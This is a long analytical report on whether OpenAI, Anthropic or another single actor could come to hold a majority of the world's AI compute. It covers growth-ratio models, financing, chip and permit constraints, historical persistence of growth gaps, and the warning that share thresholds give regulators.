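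For Patel's forecast to hold, the labs must therefore sign for much more capacity soon. Much of it would have to come from what chip makers and data-centre developers already plan to build for other customers, since a significant chip-factory upgrade takes about two years. Patel expects the labs to get it by paying more than anyone else can. Which projection is closer for 2028 depends on whether they can keep doing so. Barring long delays, the share implied by the plans looks like a minimum, while Patel's 53–62% looks more like the result if every trend continues in the labs' favour.

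### Two companies with half between them

Even if Patel is right, an even split of the 88 GW would leave each lab with 27% of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2028. One lab would need 82.5 of the 88 GW to hold half.

If the two labs kept taking 75% of additions and split them evenly, each one's share of the world's AI compute would approach 37.5% and never pass it. To reach a majority, one company would also have to win most of the other's new capacity. If that company began 2029 with 44 GW and took the whole 75% while the world kept adding 70 GW a year, it would reach half of the world's AI power capacity after 2.2 years, in early 2031.

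The labs would also rent most of this compute. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, but it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own need for compute first, Forlini reports. To depend on them less, it has begun to lease data centres more directly under a programme called Anthropic Direct. The two labs' share at the end of 2028 could still be small if compute is counted by owner instead of by user.

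## What could widen or close a growth gap

The crossing-time formula holds the growth ratio constant, but the ratio depends on what a lab can pay for compute, how much is left to buy, and how suppliers and rivals respond. Some of these forces get stronger as a lab grows, while others pull its growth back towards everyone else's. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

### Outbidding other buyers

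A lab that earns more from each chip can pay more for it. In his August interview, Dylan Patel put the cost of compute at $10–15 million a year per megawatt, and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. A lab earning that much could pay $25 million and still make a large profit, but a company earning $15 million from the same megawatt would have to drop out of the bidding.

Anthropic's revenue offers a rough check on Patel's figure of $50 million per megawatt. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If Anthropic had 3 to 4 GW running at the time, it earned $17–23 million per megawatt across its whole fleet. Patel's figure therefore probably covers only the chips that serve customers, which he puts at about 40% of a lab's compute. Forty percent of $50 million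 is $20 million, which is within that range.

At $20 million of revenue and $13 million of cost per megawatt, a lab's revenue could pay for a compute fleet 1.5 times its current size, before salaries and other expenses. To quadruple its fleet in a year, the lab would also need outside money or much higher revenue per megawatt. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times its compute bill, but it still reported a net loss of $23.3 billion. The compute bill was only $9.9 billion, so other charges must explain most of the loss, although Rubio-Licht attributes it largely to computing costs.

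Outbidding other buyers also raises the labs' own costs. Patel says almost anyone can make money at $10–15 million per megawatt by running a freely available model, so other buyers won't give up their compute at that price. He thinks the labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get about 70% of compute in 2028. At $25 million, the lab in the example could pay for only 80% of its current fleet. Long contracts at older prices would limit the increase for a while.

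The labs are also choosing to earn less now. According to Downing, less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. Patel expects labs to keep moving compute towards research because better models will earn more later. If the lab in the example cut the share of its compute that serves customers from 40% to 30%, it would have to earn $67 million per megawatt on that share, up from $50 million, to keep the same revenue.

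Recent prices give mixed evidence on whether the labs are outbidding everyone else. Patel says SpaceX rented compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt, but he expects most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. In late November, Parekh reported that SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 to $10–12 per chip an hour, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s.

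Fifty thousand H200s are only about 1% of the 5 GW fleet that Patel expects Anthropic to have at the end of 2026. Rents for another Nvidia chip, the B200, were still 48% higher than in late August, as one would expect if the labs were taking chips from everybody else. Over the same period, the price Anthropic charged per token (a small piece of text) fell 49%, so it would have to process about twice as much text per chip to earn the same revenue.

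### When growth speeds up with size

Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps build better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. If the loop is strong enough, the largest lab will grow fastest and its lead will widen without any other advantage.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined a similar mechanism for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks what happens once AI can do most work, so that a country can use its output to create more labour, which then produces more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.) In its simplest form, the growth rate is proportional to size:

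growth rate = k × Y

Here Y is the actor's size and k is a constant. If Y0 is the starting size, the size after t years is:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Two actors growing exponentially at the same rate stay in the same proportion. If each actor's growth rate is instead proportional to its size, an actor twice as large as another grows at twice the rate, and its lead keeps widening.

Suppose an actor has 2 units of compute and eight rivals have 1 unit each, so the actor's share is 20%. With k = 0.288, the actor starts out growing at a rate of 1.78x a year and each rival at 1.33x, a growth ratio of 4/3. If those rates never changed, the actor would reach half after 4.8 years. If growth speeds up with size, it reaches half when:

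2 / (1 − 2kt) = 8 / (1 − kt)

This gives kt = 3/7, or 1.5 years. By then the actor and its combined rivals each have 14 units. The equation can't hold for much longer, because it gives the actor infinite compute 1.7 years from the start.

The example depends on the rivals staying separate. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so a trading bloc's growth rate depends on its combined size. If the eight rivals grew as a bloc of 8 units, they would grow four times as fast as the actor, whose share would fall from 20% to 11% in three months. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest in this way. The mechanism is therefore better at turning a majority into near-total dominance than at producing a majority.

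He considers three other objections:

- No country makes everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on firms in many countries, so a leader that stopped trading would lose a lot of output. Davidson thinks it might accept this if fast growth soon made up the loss.
- Rivals can copy the leader's technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. Davidson finds this objection the most convincing, and thinks the leader could prevent copying only with a large, coordinated effort.
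- Members of a bloc that outgrew the world might fear that part of the bloc would later do the same to them. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this.

Critics of the copying objection reply that copying takes time. If the leader's AI made research a hundred times faster, a rival that took six months to copy a product would finish 50 years of ordinary progress behind. But Davidson expects companies in the leading country to sell their AI abroad, where foreign firms could use it to copy faster. The disagreement is mostly about how good the rivals' AI would be. A supplier such as ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could also narrow the gap by demanding a large part of the gains or waiting to deal with the runner-up. Critics think a leader with far better AI could buy such a company or build a substitute, though this might take many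 months.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world by getting ahead in AI research and then buying up most AI compute. The company could outbid others for compute either because investors prefer it or because its algorithms make better use of the chips, which is close to Patel's argument about outbidding. Davidson thinks a company could outgrow the whole economy but probably won't, since it would also need to build up more physical capital than everyone else before its rivals caught up.

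Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic started 2025 with about half as much compute as OpenAI but grew faster that year. Patel says that most leading Chinese labs have only 100–200 megawatts each and that their public models aren't far behind the best American ones. A compute lead therefore seems to have given labs only a modest advantage in model quality. This could change if AI systems start doing most AI research, because a lab's compute would then determine how many AI researchers it can run.

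### How much compute is left to take

Even if no rival responds, a lab's compute can't grow faster than the world's indefinitely. Josh You argues in a May essay for Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world only while other companies hold a lot of compute. Once the two labs use most of the world's compute, either their growth has to slow to the world's rate or the world has to build compute faster.

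The slowdown begins well before a lab reaches a majority. If a lab with share s takes a fraction f of the year's new compute while the world total grows by a factor of G, the lab's own growth factor is:

g = 1 + f × (G − 1) / s

The table shows what this means for a lab that takes half of all new chips each year while world compute grows 2.6x.

| Lab's share at the start of the year | Lab's growth factor | Growth ratio against the world total |
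|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0x | 3.46 |
| 20% | 5.0x | 1.92 |
| 30% | 3.7x | 1.41 |
| 40% | 3.0x | 1.15 |
| 50% | 2.6x | 1.00 |

A lab can keep the same growth ratio only by getting a larger share of new chips every year, so its advantage over other buyers has to keep growing.

The alternative is for the world to build faster, which would be very expensive. You estimates that AI capital spending, the money companies invest in chips and data centres, will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of the world economy, and such spending already uses up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. He calculates that if the labs' growth had converged with the world's, 4x annual growth would require spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper.

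If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world economy. In You's view, this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

Patel's figures also imply a slowdown. If the two labs held 88 GW at the end of 2028 and the world added 95 GW in 2029, the middle of his range, their power capacity could grow at most 2.1x that year, even if they took every new chip. You points out that flat spending would still add to the stock for years, so the labs would keep growing, but more slowly.

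### Chips, power and permits

Chip supply also limits how fast the labs can grow. Packaging and memory probably limited production in 2025, but Patel expects the long-run limit to be ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. According to *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave in March, ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year and will make about 100 by 2030. Chip makers need about 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of AI chips they produce per year. If all the new machines made AI chips, 70 would raise yearly production by 20 GW and 100 by 29 GW. Patel forecasts a similar rise in annual additions of about 20 GW a year, from 30 GW in 2026 to 90–100 GW in 2029.

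The financial incentive to expand chip production faster is very large. In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that investing $6 billion in chip factories could produce an extra gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt brings in about $100 billion a year. Dylan Patel agreed that production would expand eventually, but said suppliers take a long time to react. For example, Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines, only recently began planning for 100 machines a year.

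A shortage doesn't necessarily close a growth gap, because suppliers may serve the labs first. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarises Patel's view that Nvidia moved fastest to secure scarce manufacturing capacity. Buyers who ordered early therefore have an advantage that money alone can't quickly overcome. Patel also says memory makers are raising their prices fast, which leaves the labs less profit to spend on compute.

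Permits may be harder to get than electricity, which Patel thinks data-centre developers can obtain from many kinds of generator. He expects local restrictions on data centres in states such as New York and Texas to reduce supply and raise costs. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力* that Anthropic has signed deals for at least 14.8 GW since October 2025, but that parts shortages, grid connections and local opposition could delay them. Such delays would hurt labs most if their sites were concentrated in places that restrict building.

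Patel also said in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models for safety reasons, which let competing models catch up with the ones customers could buy. If regulators kept the best models off the market, the labs would earn less per megawatt and couldn't outbid other buyers by as much.

### Suppliers and rivals

Chip makers have a reason to keep several large customers, because a seller with only two buyers has little bargaining power. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* describes Patel's argument that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, finances smaller cloud companies to "engineer a multipolar world". But Nvidia could have many customers while two labs still used most of the chips. In August, Anthropic signed contracts worth $80 billion with two of these smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale, according to 龙.

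Rivals with money of their own pose a bigger obstacle. Most cloud companies need a signed customer contract before lenders will finance a data centre, so labs can often secure compute before anyone builds it. Meta and SpaceX can build first and decide later whether to use the chips themselves or rent them out. Patel calls them the only plausible candidates for third place. They would probably keep more of their compute if their own models started earning as much as the labs' models do.

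A rival can also take compute back. 龙 reports that either side can cancel SpaceX's deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. If a rival takes back 5% of the world's compute from an actor using 40%, the actor's share falls to 35%. At a growth ratio of 4/3, the actor needs about nine months to return to 40%.

Patel estimates that China gets less than 10% of the world's new AI power capacity, but he thinks it could plausibly add 50 GW in 2029, which he reckons would be equivalent to about 20 GW of American chips. These additions would make it harder for an American lab to reach a majority of the world's AI compute, even if no American rival gained on it.

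### Borrowing and revenue

AI labs plan to spend far more than they earn, so investors and lenders have to cover the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity.

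Anthropic didn't have to borrow this money itself. A separate company borrows from investors to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support for the data centres.

The largest group of loans with Broadcom's support, $24 billion, carries 5.75% interest, while $4.5 billion of loans without that support carry 8.5%. At 8.5%, the $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year, which is small compared with Anthropic's compute spending of close to $40 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' compute growth. That seems right for a programme of this size, since investors lent some of the money without Broadcom's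 guarantee.

Reaching a majority would require far more borrowing. The loans in the case study come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, counting chips and buildings. Patel's forecast has the two labs adding about 52 GW in 2028, which would cost roughly $2.3 trillion at that price. Supplier guarantees would also have to be much larger. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a larger guarantee from November, but that deal is less than 3% of the 2028 cost.

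Patel expects the AI industry to need about $5 trillion of credit through 2029, enough to push up interest rates. The Information, reporting on a panel of cloud executives, calls capital the primary bottleneck. But higher rates wouldn't necessarily close the gap. Patel thinks Anthropic would pay as much as 20% interest to borrow for extra capacity, a rate few other buyers could afford.

Lenders ultimately depend on the labs' revenue. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. They consider it natural to expect growth to slow as products mature and most potential customers start using them, but they leave open whether or when it will. Growth may already be slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again. You and Bye caution that the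 dates and figures are too uncertain to take these calculations literally.

The table shows how fast the labs' combined revenue would have to grow from August 2026 to cover the yearly cost of 88 GW by the end of 2028, when Patel expects them to have a majority.

| Cost per megawatt per year | Yearly cost of 88 GW | Revenue growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| $13 million | $1.1 trillion | 2.8x a year |
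| $25 million | $2.2 trillion | 3.7x a year |
| $40 million | $3.5 trillion | 4.5x a year |

The labs' revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so the first two rows are within the range of recent growth. But the labs would have to sustain that growth from a much higher starting point, and still pay for salaries and other expenses. Investors could cover a shortfall for a time.

If revenue growth slowed, the effect on the labs' share could take a year or more to appear. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), Anthropic has $441.7 billion of contracts marked as non-cancelable, though it can end some of them if a supplier fails to deliver. Otherwise it would have to keep paying even if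 customers left, and Rubio-Licht reports that much of its revenue isn't under long-term contract. Its share could therefore keep rising after its business weakened, then stop when it could no longer afford new contracts.

### How slowly a gap must fade

An actor whose growth advantage shrinks over time may never reach a majority, however long the advantage lasts. Each year, the ratio of the actor's compute to the rest of the world's is multiplied by the actor's growth factor divided by the rest of the world's. An actor with starting share s reaches half when the natural logarithms of these yearly multipliers add up to ln((1 − s) / s), and if the advantage shrinks too quickly, the sum never gets that high.

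Suppose an actor starts with 20% of the world's AI compute and its growth ratio is 1.5 in the first year, but the logarithm of the ratio halves every year after that. The ratios are then 1.5, 1.22, 1.11, 1.05 and so on, and the actor's share rises to 27%, 31%, 34% and 35% in the first four years. The natural logarithms of the ratios add up to less than 0.811, but reaching half from 20% takes ln(4), or 1.386. The actor's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) start at 0.25 and grow by less than a factor of 2.25, so its share stays below 36%. If the ratio had stayed at 1.5, the actor would have reached half after 3.4 years.

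More generally, let L be the logarithm of the first year's growth ratio and q the fraction of the logarithm that remains each following year. After t years the sum is L × (1 − q^t) / (1 − q), which approaches L / (1 − q). The actor therefore reaches half only if:

L / (1 − q) > ln((1 − s) / s)

This is the same as requiring a first-year growth ratio above ((1 − s) / s)^(1 − q). If the condition holds, the crossing time is:

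t = ln(1 − (1 − q) × ln((1 − s) / s) / L) / ln(q)

The table gives the first-year ratio an actor has to exceed.

| Starting share | Gap keeps 50% a year | Gap keeps 70% a year | Gap keeps 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.93 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.53 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| 40% | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their compute grew 4.9x that year while everyone else's grew about 3.0x, a ratio of 1.67. If the ratio were the same in 2026 and then faded, the two labs would still reach half of the world's compute as long as the ratio's logarithm shrank by no more than 33% a year. If it shrank by 20% a year, they would reach half after 4.0 years, in early 2030, compared with 3.0 years if the ratio stayed at 1.67.

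The labs' announced plans imply a much smaller gap. Their combined power capacity would grow 3.2x in 2026, compared with 2.9x for everyone else's, a ratio of 1.08. The plans leave out contracts the labs haven't signed and don't count the efficiency of newer chips, so the true ratio is probably higher. If it stayed at 1.08, the two labs would need about 17 years to go from 22% of the world's AI power to half.

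## How long growth gaps have lasted in other fields

An AI lab that outgrows everyone else will reach half of the world's compute only if its advantage lasts. The labs' own record covers just two or three years, but other fields have much longer records. New technologies and virus variants have often kept a fairly steady growth advantage over whatever they replaced, while most fast-growing companies and countries have slowed. AI labs are more like the companies. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

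### New technologies replacing old ones

Fisher and Pry fitted their constant-rate model to 17 cases of one technology replacing another. Peterka lists these cases with their takeover times, the years the new technology took to go from 10% of the market to 90%. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the yearly growth ratio of the new technology to the old, calculated as 81^(1 / takeover time in years).

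| Replacement | Takeover time (years) | Reached half | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 1.08 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 1.11 |
| Titanium for lead and zinc paint pigments | 26 | 1949 | 1.18 |
| Synthetic for natural tyre fibres | 17.5 | 1948 | 1.29 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 1.52 |

Peterka found that the curve fitted the data much more closely than models of economic and social systems usually do. He attributed this to short-term swings in costs and investment averaging out, so that only their long-run averages affect market shares. The swings have time to average out when a replacement takes 20 or 40 years, but they may not when a lab goes from 20% of compute to half in three or four years.

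The evidence is weaker than the close fit suggests. Fisher and Pry published in 1971, when at least seven of the 17 replacements hadn't reached 90% on their curves. The case of plastics replacing metal in cars was a forecast, since the halfway point wasn't expected until 1981. In all 17 cases the new technology was replacing the old one, so the sample can't show how often a new technology takes a few percent of a market and then stalls.

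The data were furthest from the curve for synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large outside effort supported the switch from natural rubber. Investors' money could likewise raise a lab's compute above what its revenue would support.

Later researchers questioned the assumption of a constant rate. In *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil point out that classical models of this kind ignore improvements in price and performance during the substitution. In their simulation, a threatened technology can improve in response and delay its replacement, which historians of technology call the sailing ship effect. An AI lab's rivals can also respond by raising money or ordering more chips.

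Researchers still disagree about how well S-curves predict growth. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) reports that wind and solar power grow fastest early on, then enter a long, slower phase in which their share rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year. At that steady pace, a technology's yearly growth factor relative to its competitors would fall from 1.15 at a 5% share to 1.07 at 12%. In tests on past data, the paper's measures of these phases predicted growth better than fitted S-curves did.

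Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, they present a method for forecasting any technology that follows an S-curve and test its accuracy. But their 90% interval for the world's solar generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours (trillions of kilowatt-hours), a 16-fold range. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) warns that forecasts from curves fitted to a technology's early years are especially prone to overconfidence. The labs' compute data also cover only a few early years.

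### Virus variants

Epidemiologists use the same S-shaped curve to estimate how much faster a new virus variant spreads than older ones. This advantage comes largely from the variant's biology, so it should be steadier than a company's. The paper *Increased transmissibility and global spread of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* used about 1.7 million virus sequences available by June 2021 to estimate that a person with the Delta variant infected 97% more people than a person with an older strain, and a person with Alpha 29% more.

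*Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* found that the Alpha variant (B.1.1.7) grew faster relative to its competitors in its first 31 days than any of 307 other lineages had. Its relative growth later declined only slightly.

Omicron's advantage over Delta was less steady. *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England* (Paton, Overton and Ward, 2022) found that a single rate didn't fit the replacement, and estimates that the rate fell by 54% between 14 and 15 December 2021. Omicron still replaced Delta, but a similar change would delay a lab considerably. An actor with 20% of compute and a growth ratio of 1.5 against the rest of the world reaches half after 3.4 years. If the logarithm of that ratio halved after 1.7 years, the actor would need 5.1 years in total.

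A virus variant's growth advantage depends on how much people mix as well as on its biology. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* explains that a variant that infects more people per case gains faster when the virus is spreading widely. In the simplest epidemic model, cases grow at a daily rate of (R − 1) / T, where R is the number of people each case infects and T is the average number of days between one infection and the next. Suppose T is 5, and R is 1.5 for the old variant and 2.25 for the new one. The growth rates are then 0.10 and 0.25, a gap of 0.15. If people halve their contacts, both values of R halve and so does the gap.

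A variant's advantage also depends on which other variants are circulating. *Analyzing the emerging patterns of SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron subvariants* estimates that the odds of a case being XBB rather than another variant grew 28% a week, and notes that such an advantage may shrink as a newer variant spreads. At that rate, a variant goes from 20% of cases to half in under six weeks, which leaves little time for a stronger competitor to appear. A lab needs years to make the same gain in its share of AI compute, so its rivals have far more time to catch up.

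### Fast-growing companies

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, studied US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. They counted how many grew faster than the median company for several years in a row. If growth in one year did not predict growth in the next, 3.1% of companies would do this for five years by chance.

Profit growth stayed above the median for five years in a row at 3.0% of companies. Sales growth did so at 6.3% of companies, and at 0.9% it stayed above the median for ten years, compared with the 0.1% expected by luck over ten years. Among companies with above-median sales growth for three years, 59% were above the median again the next year, but only 23% were above it in all of the next three.

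Sales are a better guide to compute than profits, because a company can keep expanding while it loses money. Chan and colleagues give the example of internet companies in the late 1990s, whose sales grew while their losses mounted. The lack of persistence in profits still matters for AI labs, because they eventually need to repay their investors and lenders.

Persistence in sales growth is also little guide to the size of the gap, which shrank over longer periods even among the fastest growers. The table shows how fast a company's sales had to grow, relative to the median company's, to put it in the top 2%. It compares large companies with the median large company.

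| Period | Yearly growth ratio, all companies | Yearly growth ratio, large companies | Total gain on the median, large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.3x |
| 5 years | 1.27 | 1.15 | 2.0x |
| 10 years | 1.16 | 1.10 | 2.6x |

A growth ratio of 4/3 was enough to put a large company in the top 2% for a single year, but hardly any sustained that ratio for five years. An actor that starts with 20% of the world's AI compute has to grow its compute by a factor four times as large as everyone else's to reach half. Few large companies outgrew the median by that much, even over ten years.

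These figures leave out companies that disappeared during the period, so they overstate growth. But Chan and colleagues measured sales per share, and a company that issues new shares to pay for its expansion, as AI labs do, grows faster in total than per share. The table therefore probably understates the ratios for such companies.

### Fast-growing countries

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, studied growth in income per person in up to 142 countries since 1950. The correlation between a country's growth rates in neighbouring decades was only 0.24 to 0.36. In their regressions, a country's growth advantage over the average shrank by roughly 70% from one decade to the next. A country that had grown 4 percentage points a year faster than average would typically grow about 1.2 points faster in the following decade.

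They also identified 28 periods in which a country's income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median period lasted nine years, though their method couldn't detect any shorter than eight. By the end of the data, 21 of the periods had finished, and growth slowed after 19 of them. Median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year, about the world average.

There were exceptions, such as Taiwan, which grew by an average of 6.8% a year for 32 years, and China, which had grown by more than 6% a year for 33 years when the data ended in 2010. Above-average growth was also more persistent than below-average growth. A long-lasting gap is therefore possible but a poor default assumption.

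Long forecasts depend heavily on how long fast growth is assumed to last. If China had kept growing at its 2000–2010 rate, its economy would reach $60 trillion in 2033. Pritchett and Summers projected about $21 trillion, assuming the usual amount of slowing. They also found that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts assumed about twice as much persistence in growth as the historical data showed. Forecasts that extend the AI labs' recent growth may also assume too much persistence.

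### Regression to the mean

Pritchett and Summers call this slowdown "regression to the mean". Growth in any period comes partly from lasting strengths and partly from luck or temporary conditions. The fastest growers tend to have been lucky, and luck usually doesn't repeat, so their growth falls back towards the average even if nothing goes wrong.

The effect is strongest when luck explains much of the gap. Alpha kept most of its lead because researchers measured its growth from many samples and much of its advantage was biological. Otherwise, one might have expected a large fall, since it was the fastest-growing of more than 300 lineages.

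OpenAI and Anthropic get attention partly because they have grown so fast, so some of their growth advantage may not repeat. Their combined compute grew about 1.67 times as much as everyone else's in 2025, and part of that ratio may be measurement error, which wouldn't repeat either. If half of the gap, measured in logarithms, were lasting, the expected next ratio would be 1.29 (the square root of 1.67). If only 30% were lasting, as in the country data, it would be 1.17. The right fraction for AI labs is unknown, but it could be higher than for countries because the labs have already signed contracts for some of their future compute.

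### What to assume after two or three years

The table shows how much the later growth ratio matters for the two labs combined. They start with 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, keep the ratio at the top of each column for two years, then switch to the ratio in the first column. All ratios are relative to the rest of the world.

| Ratio after two years | Years to reach half, starting at 1.67 | Years to reach half, starting at 4/3 |
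|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.29 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 1.15 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 1.00 | Never (38% share) | Never (28% share) |

For later years, a ratio of 1.15 to 1.3 seems more reasonable than 1.67. A large company needed a ratio of 1.15 to be in the top 2% over five years, and 1.3 is the ratio if about half of the labs' measured gap lasts. A constant 1.67 is better treated as the fast end of the range.

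The world's AI compute grows much faster than ordinary markets, and shares change more easily when the total grows quickly, so growth ratios that were very rare among companies may be easier to reach in AI compute. The world's AI compute grew 2.6x in a single recent year, while the median large company in Chan and colleagues' data would have needed about nine years to grow its sales that much.

Faster growth could also make a gap fade sooner. If an advantage shrinks as a company gets bigger, a lab could go through a decade's worth of slowing in a year or two. If it shrinks as rivals copy products or build factories, which takes time, the gap could last several years, long enough for the labs to reach half of the world's AI compute. Historical data on companies can't show which is the case, because few companies have ever grown as fast as AI labs do now.

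Past growth gaps would also be a poor guide if the compute feedback loop were strong enough to make the leading lab's growth ratio rise as its lead grew.

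## How much warning a share threshold gives

Nobody knows which growth ratio will hold for the next few years, so a government worried about one actor reaching a majority may prefer to set a warning threshold well below half and scrutinize any actor whose share crosses it. The warning time is how long that actor then takes to reach half. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

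### The warning time and its inverse

An actor that has just reached a threshold w has odds of w / (1 − w), and the crossing-time formula applies from there:

warning time = ln((1 − w) / w) / ln(growth ratio)

The growth ratio here compares the actor's growth with that of the rest of the world. With a 30% threshold and a ratio of 4/3, the warning time is 0.847 / 0.288, or 2.9 years.

Regulators are more likely to know how many years they need than which share to watch, so it helps to turn the formula round. If they want N years of notice, they have to spot the actor when N more years of growth would bring its odds to exactly 1. Its odds at that point are 1 / ratio^N, which as a share is:

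w = 1 / (1 + ratio^N)

At a growth ratio of 2, the actor's compute relative to everyone else's combined doubles each year, so it grows eightfold in three years. To have three years of notice before the actor reaches a majority, regulators therefore have to act when it has an eighth as much compute as everyone else combined, which is a share of 1/9, or 11%.

| Notice wanted | Ratio 4/3 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 1.67 | Ratio 2 |
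|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 43% | 40% | 37% | 33% |
| 2 years | 36% | 31% | 26% | 20% |
| 3 years | 30% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| 5 years | 19% | 12% | 7% | 3% |

The 1.67 column uses the ratio that OpenAI and Anthropic reached together in 2025. Their combined share was 18% at the end of that year. If the two are counted as one actor and the ratio holds, that share is just past the threshold for three years of notice.

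A fixed threshold gives less warning the faster an actor gains, so regulators have the least time to respond to the actors that most need a response. The threshold sets how many times an actor's odds must still double before it reaches a majority, but each doubling takes less time when the odds grow faster. A regulator who chose 30% to get three years of warning when the odds grow by a factor of 4/3 a year would get 2.1 years at a factor of 1.5 and 1.2 years at a factor of 2.

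If the growth ratio compares the actor with the world total rather than with the rest of the world, the share threshold that gives N years of notice is 0.5 / ratio^N. For three years of notice at a ratio of 4/3, the threshold is 21% instead of 30%. A cautious regulator would use the lower figure, since chip supply looks close to fixed for a couple of years at a time.

Errors in measuring the share also make the warning time uncertain. The 90% interval for OpenAI's compute runs from 28% below the median estimate to 25% above it. With the same relative error, an actor that appears to hold 30% could hold between 22% and 38%. At a ratio of 4/3, that would give between 1.8 and 4.5 years of warning. Regulators who wanted to be fairly sure of catching an actor before it passed 30% would have to respond when the estimate reached about 24%.

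### Jensen's 5% proposal

Greg Jensen of Bridgewater suggested a threshold of 5%, well below most of those in the table, in a Q&A with The Information. Bridgewater's profile page, *Greg Jensen*, dates the Q&A to 17 September 2026 and summarises his argument that the largest holders of AI compute should face the same kind of regulation as systemically important banks. Those banks get extra supervision because they are so large or so connected that their failure could bring down others.

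The 5% figure comes from press reports. 杨 quotes Jensen, in Chinese translation, as saying that regulation should cover any company with more than a certain proportion of global or US compute, "for example 5%". Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* gives the figure as "around 5%" and reports Jensen's warning that a few AI companies could control a substantial part of the world's compute within a few years. Jensen seems to have offered 5% as an example of roughly the right size, rather than calculating it from how much warning it would give.

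A threshold of 5% of world compute gives generous warning of a majority, 10.2 years at a ratio of 4/3 and 4.2 years at a ratio of 2. The United States has received about 72% of the compute delivered since 2022, so 5% of US compute is about 3.6% of the world's. Using this lower threshold adds 1.2 years of warning at a ratio of 4/3 and half a year at a ratio of 2.

Several companies passed a 5% share of the world's AI compute some time ago. By median estimates for the end of 2025, four of the five leading labs used more than 5% of the world's operating compute, and the fifth, SpaceXAI, used just over 5% of US compute. Among owners, Google had about 25% and Meta about 10%. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together had 36%, and none had more than Google, so at least two of them must also have been above 5%.

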